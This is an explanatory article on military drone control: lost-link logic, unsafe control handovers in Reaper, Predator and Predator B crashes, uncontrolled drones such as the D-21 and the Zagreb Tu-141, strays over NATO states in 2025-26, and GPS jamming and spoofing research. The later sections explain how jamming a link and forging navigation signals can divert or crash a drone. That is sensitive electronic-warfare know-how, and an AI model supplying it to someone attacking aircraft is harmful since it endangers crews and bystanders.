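- **02:02:11:** The Reaper touched down normally. The pilot moved the throttle to ground idle, as the procedure required, and the aircraft began to slow.
- **02:02:14:** The command link failed. The autopilot applied full power and began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away.
- **02:02:23:** The Reaper left the ground. The pilot's throttle lever was still at idle.
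- **02:02:29:** The link returned, the lost-link logic reset itself, and the engine dropped to idle to match the lever.
- **02:02:33:** The aircraft reached its greatest height, stalled and began to fall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.
- **02:02:40:** The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and commanded a steep climb, which made the stall worse.
- **02:02:44:** The Reaper hit the runway.

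The aircraft then ran off the side of the runway and struck a light box, which cut off its left wingtip. The crash injured nobody, but the aircraft was a total loss, valued at $21.5 million.

The untouched lever, still at idle, cut the aircraft's power at 02:02:29 without the pilot choosing to. The ground control station continuously sends commands based on the positions of its controls, and a lever has no position that means "no instruction". Idle was the right setting for slowing down after touchdown, but 18 seconds later the aircraft was climbing.

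Reaper landing crews have two standard ways to prevent this. They can match their controls to what the autopilot is doing, which in a go-around means full throttle and a moderate climb, so that their commands are harmless when the link returns. Or they can switch off the ground data terminal, which keeps the link down and leaves the autopilot flying the aircraft. The sensor operator is supposed to check the pilot's throttle and pitch settings. Crews discuss these steps before every departure and arrival.

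### What the board found

According to the head of the board, the two causes were the loss of the command link and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. He also found that the crew had overlooked the warnings and that the pilot's steep pitch command had made the stall worse.

Poor radio conditions contributed too. A damaged connector on one of the aircraft's antenna cables had forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement less suited to landing. The ground terminal was out of alignment, and its fibre-optic connection to the control station had degraded. General Atomics could not determine how the link came back.

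The criticism of the crew is largely fair. They had had link problems every day of their deployment, and they could see that the aircraft was going around, although they did not realise that lost-link logic had triggered the go-around. The cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew disconnecting the terminal was an option. The crew had 15 seconds between the loss and the return of the link, which was enough time to push one lever forward.

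But the board did not list the automatic return of control as a cause or contributing factor, even though the idle lever would have done no harm without it. The autopilot was flying the aircraft successfully until the link interrupted it. Better training makes a missed step less likely, but with this design one missed step can still destroy a working aircraft.

### Similar failures during take-off

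The Air Force had lost a Predator to much the same problem eight years earlier. In April 2015, a crew was taking off from a base in the US Central Command region. They were using a crowded start-up frequency and a degraded transmitter, which caused the command link to drop out about 20 seconds into the take-off roll, just after the aircraft passed 40 knots. The autopilot selected full power and held the runway heading.

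The Predator had been drifting left, and when it did not respond to right rudder, the pilot added more. Two seconds after the lost-link warning, he ordered the sensor operator to shut off the ground terminal. According to the U.S. Air Force, he gave the order three times over six seconds, and also told the sensor operator to get up, before the sensor operator stood and turned off the switch. The step took about eight seconds.

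During those eight seconds the link briefly came back and delivered an idle throttle setting and a large right rudder command, and the Predator swerved across the runway. Then the link failed again, and the autopilot returned to full power and straightened the nose wheel while the aircraft was heading about 30 degrees away from the runway. The Predator never reached flying speed. Rough ground tore off its landing gear and tail, and the damage came to $4.66 million.

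The same eight seconds would have been fast enough at Kanoya, where the link stayed down for 15 seconds. Crews can't know in advance how long they have, so the switch needs to be within easy reach.

The runway default can also fail without a returning link causing the damage. In June 2021 a Reaper was taking off from another base in the Central Command region when it lost its return link. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, attributes the loss of the link to interference from another aircraft that had powered up near the Reaper's ground terminal. The pilot had been correcting the Reaper's tendency to turn left. Once the Reaper was above 50 knots and no longer detected a command signal, its software continued the take-off but did not correct the turn. The aircraft ran off the left side of the runway, hit a sign and caught fire, causing a loss of about $18 million.

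AFSOC's summary does not explain why the command signal disappeared as well as the return link. The interference may have blocked both, or the crew may have switched off its transmitter, as the Predator checklist required after a link failure on the ground. Switching it off would have removed the crew's only means of steering.

Interference from friendly forces is a particular problem at airfields, because several crews may be starting, launching and landing aircraft close together. In September 2020, a Reaper landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait received a second command signal from a crew trying to launch its own aircraft, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021). Bases can reduce this risk by checking frequencies and by keeping other drones switched off while one is on the runway, though that slows launches.

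Even a prompt order to shut off the transmitter may not save the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Reaper take-off in which a warning message appeared after the aircraft had reached 78 knots, the speed for lift-off. The sensor operator called for an abort. When the aircraft left the ground anyway, the pilot ordered "Kill the GDT", meaning the ground data terminal. The Reaper got no higher than 18 feet before it slammed back onto the runway and veered off.

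### Changing consoles near Nogales

A crew can also transfer control to a console with the wrong settings while the aircraft is far from any runway. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, the model the Air Force calls the Reaper, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. It crashed about 10 nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched consoles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil transport accidents in the United States, published the details in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

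The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

| Lever position | On the pilot's console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Camera iris locked |
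| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind, engine stops | Camera iris closes |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. When the pilot's console froze at about half past three in the morning, he asked the camera operator to move and switched control to the second console. The checklist required him to match the levers first, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The recorded data show the lever in the stop position one second after the switch. Three seconds later, the display showed an engine-out warning.

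The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console was not showing engine data in its main view, and every fault triggered the same warning tone. A technician heard the tone and assumed it meant the satellite connection was lost. The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too and shut off the ground transmitter to send the aircraft onto its lost-link route.

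That step would have saved the Reaper at Kanoya, but at Nogales it removed the best chance of saving the aircraft. The second console was working, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. Once the transmitter was off, nobody could reopen the fuel valve, because the aircraft had shut down its backup satellite link to save its battery. The aircraft could not reopen the valve by itself.

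The lost-link procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet. The Predator B began the route, but without engine power it could only glide. It sank below the ground station's line of sight and crashed about 17 minutes after the console change, within 100 yards of a house. The accident injured nobody.

The stored plan also set the initial lost-link height too low. Another pilot had entered 9,000 feet before the flight, although the aircraft's reserved airspace began at 14,000 feet. The NTSB found that a pilot had entered a height suited to the take-off area and had not raised it as the aircraft moved on. Even with its engine running, the Predator B might have flown lower than controllers expected and been less likely to regain its line-of-sight link.

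According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor, who had to be present under the terms of his approval to fly. The pilot had 519 hours on the smaller Predator, which had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. The board also criticised the maintenance. A log at the station listed 16 console lockups since December 2005, and staff had usually responded by switching the equipment off and on. On the evening of the flight, a technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which may have moved an unsolved fault from one to the other.

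The danger was known before the Nogales crash. In July 2004, a similar change of operating positions had cut off the fuel to a US Coast Guard drone, but its crew restarted the engine. A change proposed after the Nogales crash would block a transfer between consoles when their levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess whether it would work because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the design details.

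The Air Force Predator crashed in March 2016 after a console change left its throttle at idle. It either had no such block or had one that did not work when the first console was frozen.

### When the link works and the command is wrong

In all of these accidents, the aircraft could check only whether it was receiving a usable signal. A lost-link system starts when the signal fails and stops when the signal returns. It has no direct way to check whether anyone meant to send the command.

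The same weakness exists when the link never fails. In April 2019 the Air Force lost a Reaper after a loose washer caused false commands, which a working link carried to the aircraft. The stored route home did not help because only a lost link would have triggered it. A crew that recognised the commands as false could have cut the link.

The U.S. Air Force describes another Reaper accident in which a backup landing crew took control with incorrectly calibrated levers. Calibration matches each lever position to a command, so the crew could have set every lever correctly and still sent the wrong command. The aircraft went out of control, and all three of its flight control assemblies failed. The Air Force had to guide it into the ground in an unpopulated area.

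A live link can also interfere with the stored plan when the crew cannot use the link. In August 2021 a workstation locked up while a crew was flying an RQ-4 Global Hawk over North Dakota, and the aircraft had to return to base on its preprogrammed route. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that the pilot failed to cut the ground connection before the aircraft reached the start of its landing approach. The aircraft failed to descend as planned and crashed in a field near Grand Forks Air Force Base.

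### Ways to return control more safely

One possible remedy is to keep the autopilot in control until the pilot confirms he or she is ready. ICAO's civil rules already require this kind of deliberate action. At Kanoya, this remedy would have kept the engine at full power at 02:02:29, and the pilot could have taken over during a stable climb.

But confirmation takes time, and sometimes the autopilot is wrong. Suppose a drone is rolling at 50 knots on a heading 30 degrees away from the runway when its link returns. If confirmation takes two seconds, the aircraft travels 169 feet and moves about 84 feet sideways, enough to take it from the centre line of a 150-foot-wide runway onto the grass. A pilot with immediate control might have kept it on the pavement. Designers could require confirmation only in the air, but the April 2015 Predator swerved because of a command that arrived on the ground.

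Confirmation also shows only that someone is present, not that the controls are set correctly. In an accident in February 2024, no link failed, and the pilot deliberately ended the automatic take-off. He had not moved the throttle to 100%, so the engine dropped to idle when he switched to manual control. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, the aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds later. The pilot had increased the throttle only one second before impact.

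Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* covers what appears to be the same accident. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that correcting the throttle within 18 seconds would probably have prevented the crash. The Kanoya crew had much less time after regaining control, because its aircraft stalled in four seconds.

A stronger safeguard would compare the settings at the console with those the autopilot is using, and refuse the transfer if they differ too much. This is close to the change proposed after Nogales. The check would have caught a throttle set to idle while the engine was at full power, or a fuel lever in the cutoff position. To catch a calibration error, the system would have to compare the commands themselves, not just the lever positions.

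Designers could also make the aircraft wait for a few seconds of steady signal before returning control. That would filter out a brief return of the signal like the one in April 2015, but at Kanoya a three-second wait would only have delayed the loss of power from 02:02:29 to 02:02:32.

The table shows which of these measures would probably have kept the harmful command from taking effect in four of the accidents.

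| Measure | Nogales, 2006 | Take-off, April 2015 | Kanoya, 2023 | Take-off, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a steady signal | No | Yes | No, only delayed it | No |
| Ask the pilot to confirm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse if settings differ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of them would necessarily have stopped the false commands of April 2019, because control was not changing hands. Limiting which commands the aircraft accepts might have, for example by rejecting idle power during a climb close to the ground. But a pilot may have good reason to send an unusual command, such as cutting the fuel to a burning engine.

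Comparing settings could also lock out a crew that urgently needs control, because a frozen console may not be able to report its lever positions and a faulty sensor could make matching settings appear to differ. The system therefore needs an override, but a crew may use it because they are in a hurry, which is also why the Nogales pilot skipped the checklist.

Motors could instead move the pilot's levers to follow the autopilot, so that the levers already match its settings when the link returns. That would add hardware to every console, and the motors could follow the autopilot only while the return link was working. The return link worked throughout at Kanoya, but in the June 2021 incident the crew lost it.

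A cheaper improvement would be to display the aircraft's actual throttle setting beside the one the console was about to send, with a distinct alarm if the two differed. After Nogales, the NTSB asked for separate warnings for the most serious faults, in order of urgency. A clearer warning would leave the pilot with full authority over the aircraft, but the crew would still have to notice the problem and correct it within seconds.

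## Drones that continue the mission without a link

A safer handover helps only if a crew expects to take control again. For some missions, planners program the drone to continue if its link fails, and many long-range attack drones fly without any control link. An enemy can't stop either kind just by jamming the command link, but the drone's own side may also be unable to stop it.

### When carrying on makes sense

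Continuing the mission works best when the operators would have had little to do. If the link fails, a reconnaissance drone photographing a fixed list of places can keep following its route and store the pictures on board. The operators lose the live video and the chance to change the plan, but they still get the photographs when the drone returns.

One-way attack drones fly to stored coordinates and explode there. Returning is rarely an option, because most can't land and few crews would want them to come back with a live warhead. In practice, planners choose between having the drone continue and having it crash on the way.

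Planners also set drones to continue the mission when they expect jamming. Armies put jammers around the places they most want to protect, so a drone set to do anything else when it loses its link would abandon the mission close to its target.

A drone that continues its mission after losing its link is easier to correct than one that never had a link. Until the link drops, the crew can check the flight, fix a bad route or call the drone back, and they may get another chance if the signal returns. A drone that never had a link can't be corrected after launch, so a mistyped coordinate stays wrong for the whole flight, and nobody may find out until the drone comes down.

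### What limits the flight

When nobody can intervene, something on board has to end the flight. Some limits work only if the drone knows where it is.

| Limit | What it does | If the drone's computed position is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Stops the engine when the tank is empty | Still works, but the drone can come down anywhere within range |
| Timer | Ends the flight after a set time | Still works, but in the wrong place |
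| Route | Ends the flight at the last waypoint | The drone may reach the wrong place, or never register that it has arrived |
| Geographic limit | Ends the flight or turns the drone back at a stored boundary | The drone may cross the boundary without detecting it, or stop too early |

Suppose a drone flies east at 150 km/h towards a target 90 minutes away, and jamming blocks its satellite navigation at the start. It holds its heading but cannot measure a 36 km/h wind from the south. Its planners have stored a boundary 20 kilometres north of the planned track. The drone crosses that boundary after about 33 minutes, but its computer does not respond because it still places the drone on the track. A timer set for 95 minutes would end the flight, but by then the drone would be 57 kilometres off course.

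Good inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation, would detect most of that drift. But its own errors grow with time, and accurate equipment is expensive for an aircraft that flies only once.

Planners could also have the drone end its flight whenever it could no longer determine its position reliably. That would protect the neighbours, but the enemy could then end the mission by jamming satellite navigation instead of the command link.

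### The D-21 that missed a waypoint

In November 1969 the United States lost a D-21 reconnaissance drone that had probably failed to register a waypoint. Lockheed built the D-21 under the code name Tagboard. It was launched from a B-52 bomber and flew at more than three times the speed of sound. It was supposed to photograph its targets, return to a recovery area, eject its camera module for collection and then destroy itself.

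The military wanted to use the TAGBOARD drone over China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *TAGBOARD Operational Missions* (1969) records that the Chiefs asked in February 1969 to resume reconnaissance over South China, which the Secretary of State had suspended in March 1968. In August 1969 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran American spy satellites, said the drone had met its main test objectives and recommended a limited mission.

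According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Missions* (1970), the launch on 10 November went well. The drone reached 84,000 feet and Mach 3.27, or more than 30 miles a minute.

The trouble probably began at the third waypoint, 363 miles from the launch. The drone's computer counted this type of waypoint as reached once the calculated distance to it fell to ten miles. After the flight, the National Reconnaissance Office found that errors in the computer's trigonometry added up to 11.6 miles at that point. The calculated distance may therefore never have fallen to ten miles, however close the drone came.

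At the third waypoint, the drone was supposed to continue straight ahead and switch off its command receiver and its telemetry, the data it sent back to the B-52. Telemetry showed the drone nine miles past the waypoint but did not confirm that its computer had registered the waypoint. A back-up command from the B-52 then switched both systems off, after which nobody could contact the drone.

If the computer was still waiting for the third waypoint, it would never have started the later turns. The National Reconnaissance Office concluded that the drone should have flown almost straight until its fuel ran out, then destroyed itself as it descended through 52,500 feet. It expected the debris to land about 75 miles east of the Aral Sea, in what is now Kazakhstan.

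That is a calculation of where the drone should have gone, and the analysts added that it could have broken up or failed mechanically anywhere on the way. Better evidence that it reached the Soviet Union came in 1986, when a CIA official gave Ben Rich, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, a panel from the drone that had come from a Soviet intelligence officer. Accounts of this episode usually place the crash in Siberia, which doesn't match the predicted site. They also give the target as the Lop Nor nuclear test site in north-western China, while the 1970 memorandum describes a mission over South China. The panel supports the account that the drone flew on into Soviet territory, but it doesn't confirm why.

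The self-destruct trigger depended on height, so it could work even though the drone had lost its place on the route. But it did not limit how far the drone flew before self-destructing, and it left enough wreckage for Soviet engineers to study and plan a copy, which they never built.

The missing confirmation was a warning, and it came while the link still worked. If the receiver had stayed on until the drone confirmed the waypoint, the B-52's crew could have ordered the drone to self-destruct, provided it was still within radio range. The drone flew 30 miles a minute, so they would have had little time to decide.

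### The Zagreb crash of March 2022

The Tu-141 is a six-tonne Soviet reconnaissance drone that flies a route stored before launch and lands by parachute. Late on 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, one flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. The explosion damaged about 40 parked cars but injured nobody, according to TribLive, an American news site.

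Euronews (2022) reports that a panel of experts found the drone had carried an aerial bomb, which exploded on impact. NATO's secretary general had said five days after the crash that the drone carried no weapon.

The drone had crossed into Croatia at about 1,000 metres and crashed seven minutes later. Even if Croatia had launched a fighter at once, the pilot would probably not have had time to catch the drone and choose a safe place to shoot it down. Hungarian radar had detected the drone earlier, but according to the Croatian government, Prime Minister Andrej Plenković said nobody had notified Croatia before the drone crossed the border.

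Investigators found that the parachute had failed. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that the drone had begun to land before it crashed, so at least part of its stored programme was apparently still running. The failed parachute explains why the drone hit the ground so hard, but not why it was over Zagreb. It could have reached the end of a wrongly entered route, or its navigation could have failed on a correct one.

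Croatian journalists suggested that somebody might have confused Jarun, the district where the drone fell, with Yarun, a place in western Ukraine, and looked up the wrong coordinates. No official finding supports this. The mistake would also have produced a route hundreds of kilometres long across three NATO countries, which anyone checking it on a map should have noticed.

It is also uncertain who launched the drone. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it. Jennings (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, points out that Russia no longer operated the Tu-141 and that Zagreb was beyond the drone's published range of 1,000 kilometres from Russian territory. A launch from western Ukraine was possible, though the reported path could also have included Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that Russia backs.

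Croatia's defence minister at first spoke of signs pointing to both countries, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Ministar obrane o padu letjelice u Zagrebu*. TribLive reports that in April investigators also indicated that Ukraine was more likely to have launched the drone, partly because of fresh traces of paint, but they had not reached a firm conclusion.

According to Euronews, the investigators were unwilling to say who sent the drone or what its target was, so they may have known more than they published. In November 2022 the defence minister told parliament that the countries the drone had crossed had made its operator's identity a state secret. Ukraine is the most likely operator on the public evidence. The fault that sent the drone to Zagreb is still unknown.

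### Stray drones over NATO countries in 2025 and 2026

The Zagreb drone was a rare case in 2022. By 2026, long-range drones were repeatedly crossing into neighbouring countries, mostly during Ukrainian strikes on north-western Russia. The competing explanations for these crossings are operator error, interference that pushed the drone off its route, and a deliberate decision to send it across the border.

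#### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland, while Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. The number of drones alone does not prove intent. A single technical fault is unlikely to affect that many, but jamming can affect a whole group at once.

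#### Finland: jamming and wind

Finland has the clearest official finding on cause. *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* lists three drones found in March 2026 near Kouvola, Luumäki and Parikkala, and a fourth found in April near Iitti. All four carried explosives, and one still had an unexploded warhead (Inayatullah, 2026, *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*).

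In September the Finnish police and Border Guard concluded that the drones had come from Ukraine and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. They found that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed the drones off course (Lehto, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, 2026). The prosecutor closed the cases. The police said this did not mean the drones had entered Finnish airspace lawfully (Kaleva, *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat*, 2026).

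The drones' low cost may have made them easier to divert. Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* describes the March aircraft as simple decoys, which Ukraine sends in large numbers so that Russia wastes expensive missiles on them. A decoy has to be cheap, so it probably lacks the navigation equipment needed to correct for wind during jamming.

#### Latvia: the claim of deliberate diversion

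On 7 May 2026 two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian but said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. But the claim comes from the country that launched the drones, which had good reason to blame Russia, so it is weaker evidence than the Finnish investigation.

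It also goes further than the Finnish finding. Russia has an obvious reason to jam navigation around its ports, and a drone that loses its position there may drift across a border without anyone intending it. Steering a drone to a chosen place would require spoofing, in which false signals make its receiver compute the wrong position. A drone's navigation records might show whether it was jammed or spoofed, but few survive the crash. On 14 August, allied fighters shot down a Ukrainian drone near Rugāji that had come from Belarus. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts* attributes its arrival "most likely" to Russian electronic warfare, but does not claim that Russia chose where it went.

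Some of the drones over Latvia were Ukrainian, but *Latvia Explains the Drone Blast* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Latvian military believes an aircraft detected on 1 November was probably a Geran, the Russian version of an Iranian one-way attack drone.

#### Estonia: 39 entries

The fullest published count comes from Estonia, where Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He said the possible causes were human or technical errors in setting routes, electronic interference, and damage from Russian air defences.

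The origin of one of the six is less certain than the count implies. A drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant at 3:43 a.m. on 25 March and exploded. Prosecutors consulted Ukrainian experts but could not establish where it came from because too little of it survived, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). They found no grounds to think anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia.

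Other flights are hard to explain from radar alone. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian border city of Narva on 1 September, then turned back towards Russia before crossing the border. It might have recovered its satellite signal, or the turn might have been part of its route. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November. One reached Estonia after flying over Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem said he had no confirmed explanation for it.

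Russia alleges that the crossings are intentional. In the Russian state media report *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*, Николаев (2026) repeats a Russian diplomat's claim that Estonia lets Ukraine use its airspace for attacks. Finland's security service rejected similar claims about Finnish involvement, according to UNN's *Finnish intelligence service reports Russian fakes after drone incidents*.

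Herem's figures are also evidence against the Russian claim. Ukraine sent thousands of drones at targets near Estonia over the same period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonian airspace, and most of those stayed for only minutes. An agreed corridor should have carried more traffic. The true number may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, but they would have to have missed very many flights to change this conclusion.

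### Is it worth giving up recall?

The military case for continuing is strong because, if every drone went home when it lost its command link, a defender could turn back a whole attack without firing. A jammer can cover a wide area and be used repeatedly, while a missile destroys one drone at most. If the drones continue without the link, the defender has to jam their navigation, hide the target or shoot.

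Militaries have also long accepted weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells and many missiles, but losing recall matters more on a longer flight. A shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a drone flying at 150 km/h takes six hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away. In that time civilians may move into the target area, friendly troops may capture it or the two sides may agree a ceasefire.

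A receiver that accepts only a cancel order could restore some of that control. If no order arrived, the drone would continue, so an enemy would gain nothing by jamming the channel. The order would need strong authentication so that the enemy could not forge it, and over long distances it would have to come by satellite. The American test ranges' satellite prototype was not reliable enough for them, but even a much less reliable channel would be an improvement for a drone that otherwise cannot be recalled. The main obstacles are cost, especially for decoys, and the risk that someone recovers the equipment from a crashed drone.

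An order to cancel the mission would stop a stray drone only if its operators knew it had strayed, and a drone without a return link can't report its position. The remaining option is to program the drone with rules for when to end its flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming disrupts the navigation of 300 drones out of 1,000, and that 280 of these recover and fly on while 20 stray into another country. If every drone ended its flight as soon as its navigation failed, the planners would lose 280 missions to prevent 20 border crossings, or 14 missions for each crossing prevented.

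If 250 of the 280 recovered the link within ten minutes, a rule that ended the flight after that time would destroy only the other 30. But a drone at 150 km/h flies 25 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could cross a nearby border before the rule took effect. Ending the flight also crashes the drone, possibly with a live warhead, onto whatever is below.

Planners who weigh only their own missions will usually let a drone continue without a link, because much of the burden of a stray drone falls on other countries. Herem said that keeping Estonia's means of destroying drones ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year. Routing the drones further from the border would reduce that burden, but Russia's Baltic port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine has attacked repeatedly, is so close to Estonia and Finland that a drone flying there could enter either country without drifting far.

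## Jamming, false navigation signals and Iran's capture of the RQ-170

Finnish investigators concluded that stray Ukrainian drones had crossed the border because of jamming and wind, and that no one had steered them there. An enemy might also try to steer a drone deliberately. In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone. An Iranian engineer said Iran had captured it by jamming its control link and giving it a false position, while the United States blamed a malfunction.

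### How an enemy could use a default

Encryption makes it hard to forge a command to a military drone, but it doesn't prevent jamming. Once the link has been down long enough, the aircraft carries out its stored plan. An enemy who has learned or guessed that plan can trigger it when they choose by jamming the link, without breaking the encryption.

The US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had warned about this in an April 2011 report, before the capture. According to a summary by the drone news site UAS Vision, the board found that the technology for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available, and that an unsophisticated enemy could build small GPS jammers that worked over a limited area. It also warned that the Air Force could lose an aircraft if an enemy spoofed or hijacked its link.

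Jamming a drone's control link triggers its stored lost-link plan, and false navigation signals can then divert the drone from the planned route. An autopilot follows a route by comparing each stored waypoint with the aircraft's computed position. Suppose a drone's base is 100 nautical miles due east, and false signals place the drone 10 nautical miles north of its true position. The autopilot steers south to correct the apparent error, and the drone ends up 10 nautical miles south of its base while its computer records a normal arrival.

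A crew with a working link could detect false navigation signals by comparing the camera picture with a map. Jamming the link prevents the crew from making that check or correcting the course. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) point out in *Hacking Drones* that a lost-link plan assumes the navigation system is working properly. They knew of no satisfactory solution for a drone that loses its control signal and satellite navigation together.

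Jamming can also do harm without false signals. In May 2012, operators in South Korea lost control of a Camcopter S-100, a 150-kilogram reconnaissance helicopter, and it crashed into its own ground control station. The crash killed an engineer and injured two operators. Wesson and Humphreys think GPS jamming from North Korea most likely started the sequence of events, which also included operator mistakes.

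If a drone is programmed to fly home when it loses its link, false navigation signals may divert it. If it circles instead, an enemy may only need to keep the link jammed until the drone runs out of fuel.

### The Texas field tests of 2012

The capture of the RQ-170 led engineers at the University of Texas at Austin to test whether false GPS signals could take over a drone. The Department of Homeland Security let them try at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, provided they brought their own aircraft. They used a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter of a type flown by police forces. It was about five feet long and weighed around ten pounds.

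*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test on 19 June. The helicopter hovered at about 60 feet while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. Todd Humphreys, who led the research, told Congress the following month that a safety pilot took over at about 10 feet and prevented a crash (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2013).

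The helicopter had two protections against false GPS signals, but neither stopped the attack. Its computer took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height reported by GPS. But it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the helicopter's next position, and the false speed was enough to force it down. The receiver could also reject a satellite signal that disagreed with the others, but this check failed because the false signals all agreed.

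The test fell far short of capturing a military drone, since the target was hovering nearby and used only civilian GPS. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), which covers the work from the manufacturer's side, describes the takeover of an "unprotected" aircraft "in ideal conditions". The team did not jam the control link or divert the helicopter from a stored route home. The test showed that a false position can move an aircraft, but not that an enemy could land one safely at a chosen place.

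Shepard and colleagues thought it would be easy to crash a drone with false navigation signals but hard to control it precisely. Whoever sends the signals must know the drone's true position to within a few metres and predict how its autopilot will respond. Humphreys testified that, in practice, this means tracking the drone by radar or laser.

In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) studied what could happen after the takeover. They count a drone as captured once someone else can eventually dictate the position and speed it computes. Their analysis and simulations indicated that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. They also report a field test in which a helicopter drone crashed because of unrecoverable navigation errors. This conflicts with Humphreys's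 testimony about the safety pilot, unless they mean a different test run.

Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) objected in *Tractor Beam* that the simulated drone kept changing direction and that the model left out the fallback modes of real consumer drones, such as hovering when satellite navigation fails. The researchers, most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, wanted a way to lead hostile drones out of airports and military bases. In field experiments and simulations, they steered four models of consumer drone to within 20 degrees of the intended direction.

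Manufacturers had designed the recovery from these fallback modes for places where buildings block the signal, and hadn't considered that somebody might send a false one. Three of the four models automatically returned to satellite navigation when a signal came back. The fourth didn't, and false signals no longer affected it once it had switched to its fallback. The Reaper at Kanoya had a weakness similar to that of the other three, because it accepted commands as soon as its link came back.

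### What inertial navigation and encrypted signals change

An enemy can't jam an inertial navigation system or feed it false signals by radio, but the system drifts. If it drifts by one nautical mile an hour, an aircraft that flies home for three hours without GPS will be about three nautical miles off. A landing crew could probably still reach the aircraft by radio, but the aircraft couldn't find a runway by itself.

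Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct drift in their inertial navigation systems, so false satellite signals can introduce errors. If the false position moves slowly enough, the computer may mistake the difference for inertial drift and adjust the accurate inertial position to match the false one. Humphreys testified that even on a crewed aircraft, the autopilot and the pilots might both fail to notice an error that built up gradually.

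Better inertial sensors make false navigation signals easier to detect. In Humphreys's example, they might cut the false acceleration that goes unnoticed to a fifth of what a small drone would miss. But they help only if the designers program the computer to look for suspicious differences between the inertial readings and the navigation signals.

Encrypted signals are a stronger defence against forgery. GPS satellites broadcast an open civilian signal and an encrypted military one, and Humphreys stressed that his tests concerned only civilian GPS. Shepard and colleagues say the military signals would be "incredibly difficult" to spoof. They also report other experts' conjecture that an enemy could jam the military signals and forge the civilian ones, if the drone's designers had programmed it to switch to civilian GPS when it lost the military signals. Nobody has shown publicly that the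 RQ-170 had this fallback.

A receiver can also check for signs of an attack. Humphreys said that a simple measurement of radio power near the GPS frequencies would have revealed the false signals at White Sands, though it wouldn't catch every attack. Planners would still have to decide what the aircraft should do after detecting an attack. Shepard and colleagues recommend a mode that works without GPS. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that no single substitute for GPS works in all conditions, so it proposes combining several that use camera images, terrain, the earth's magnetic field and inertial sensors.

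### How the RQ-170 was lost

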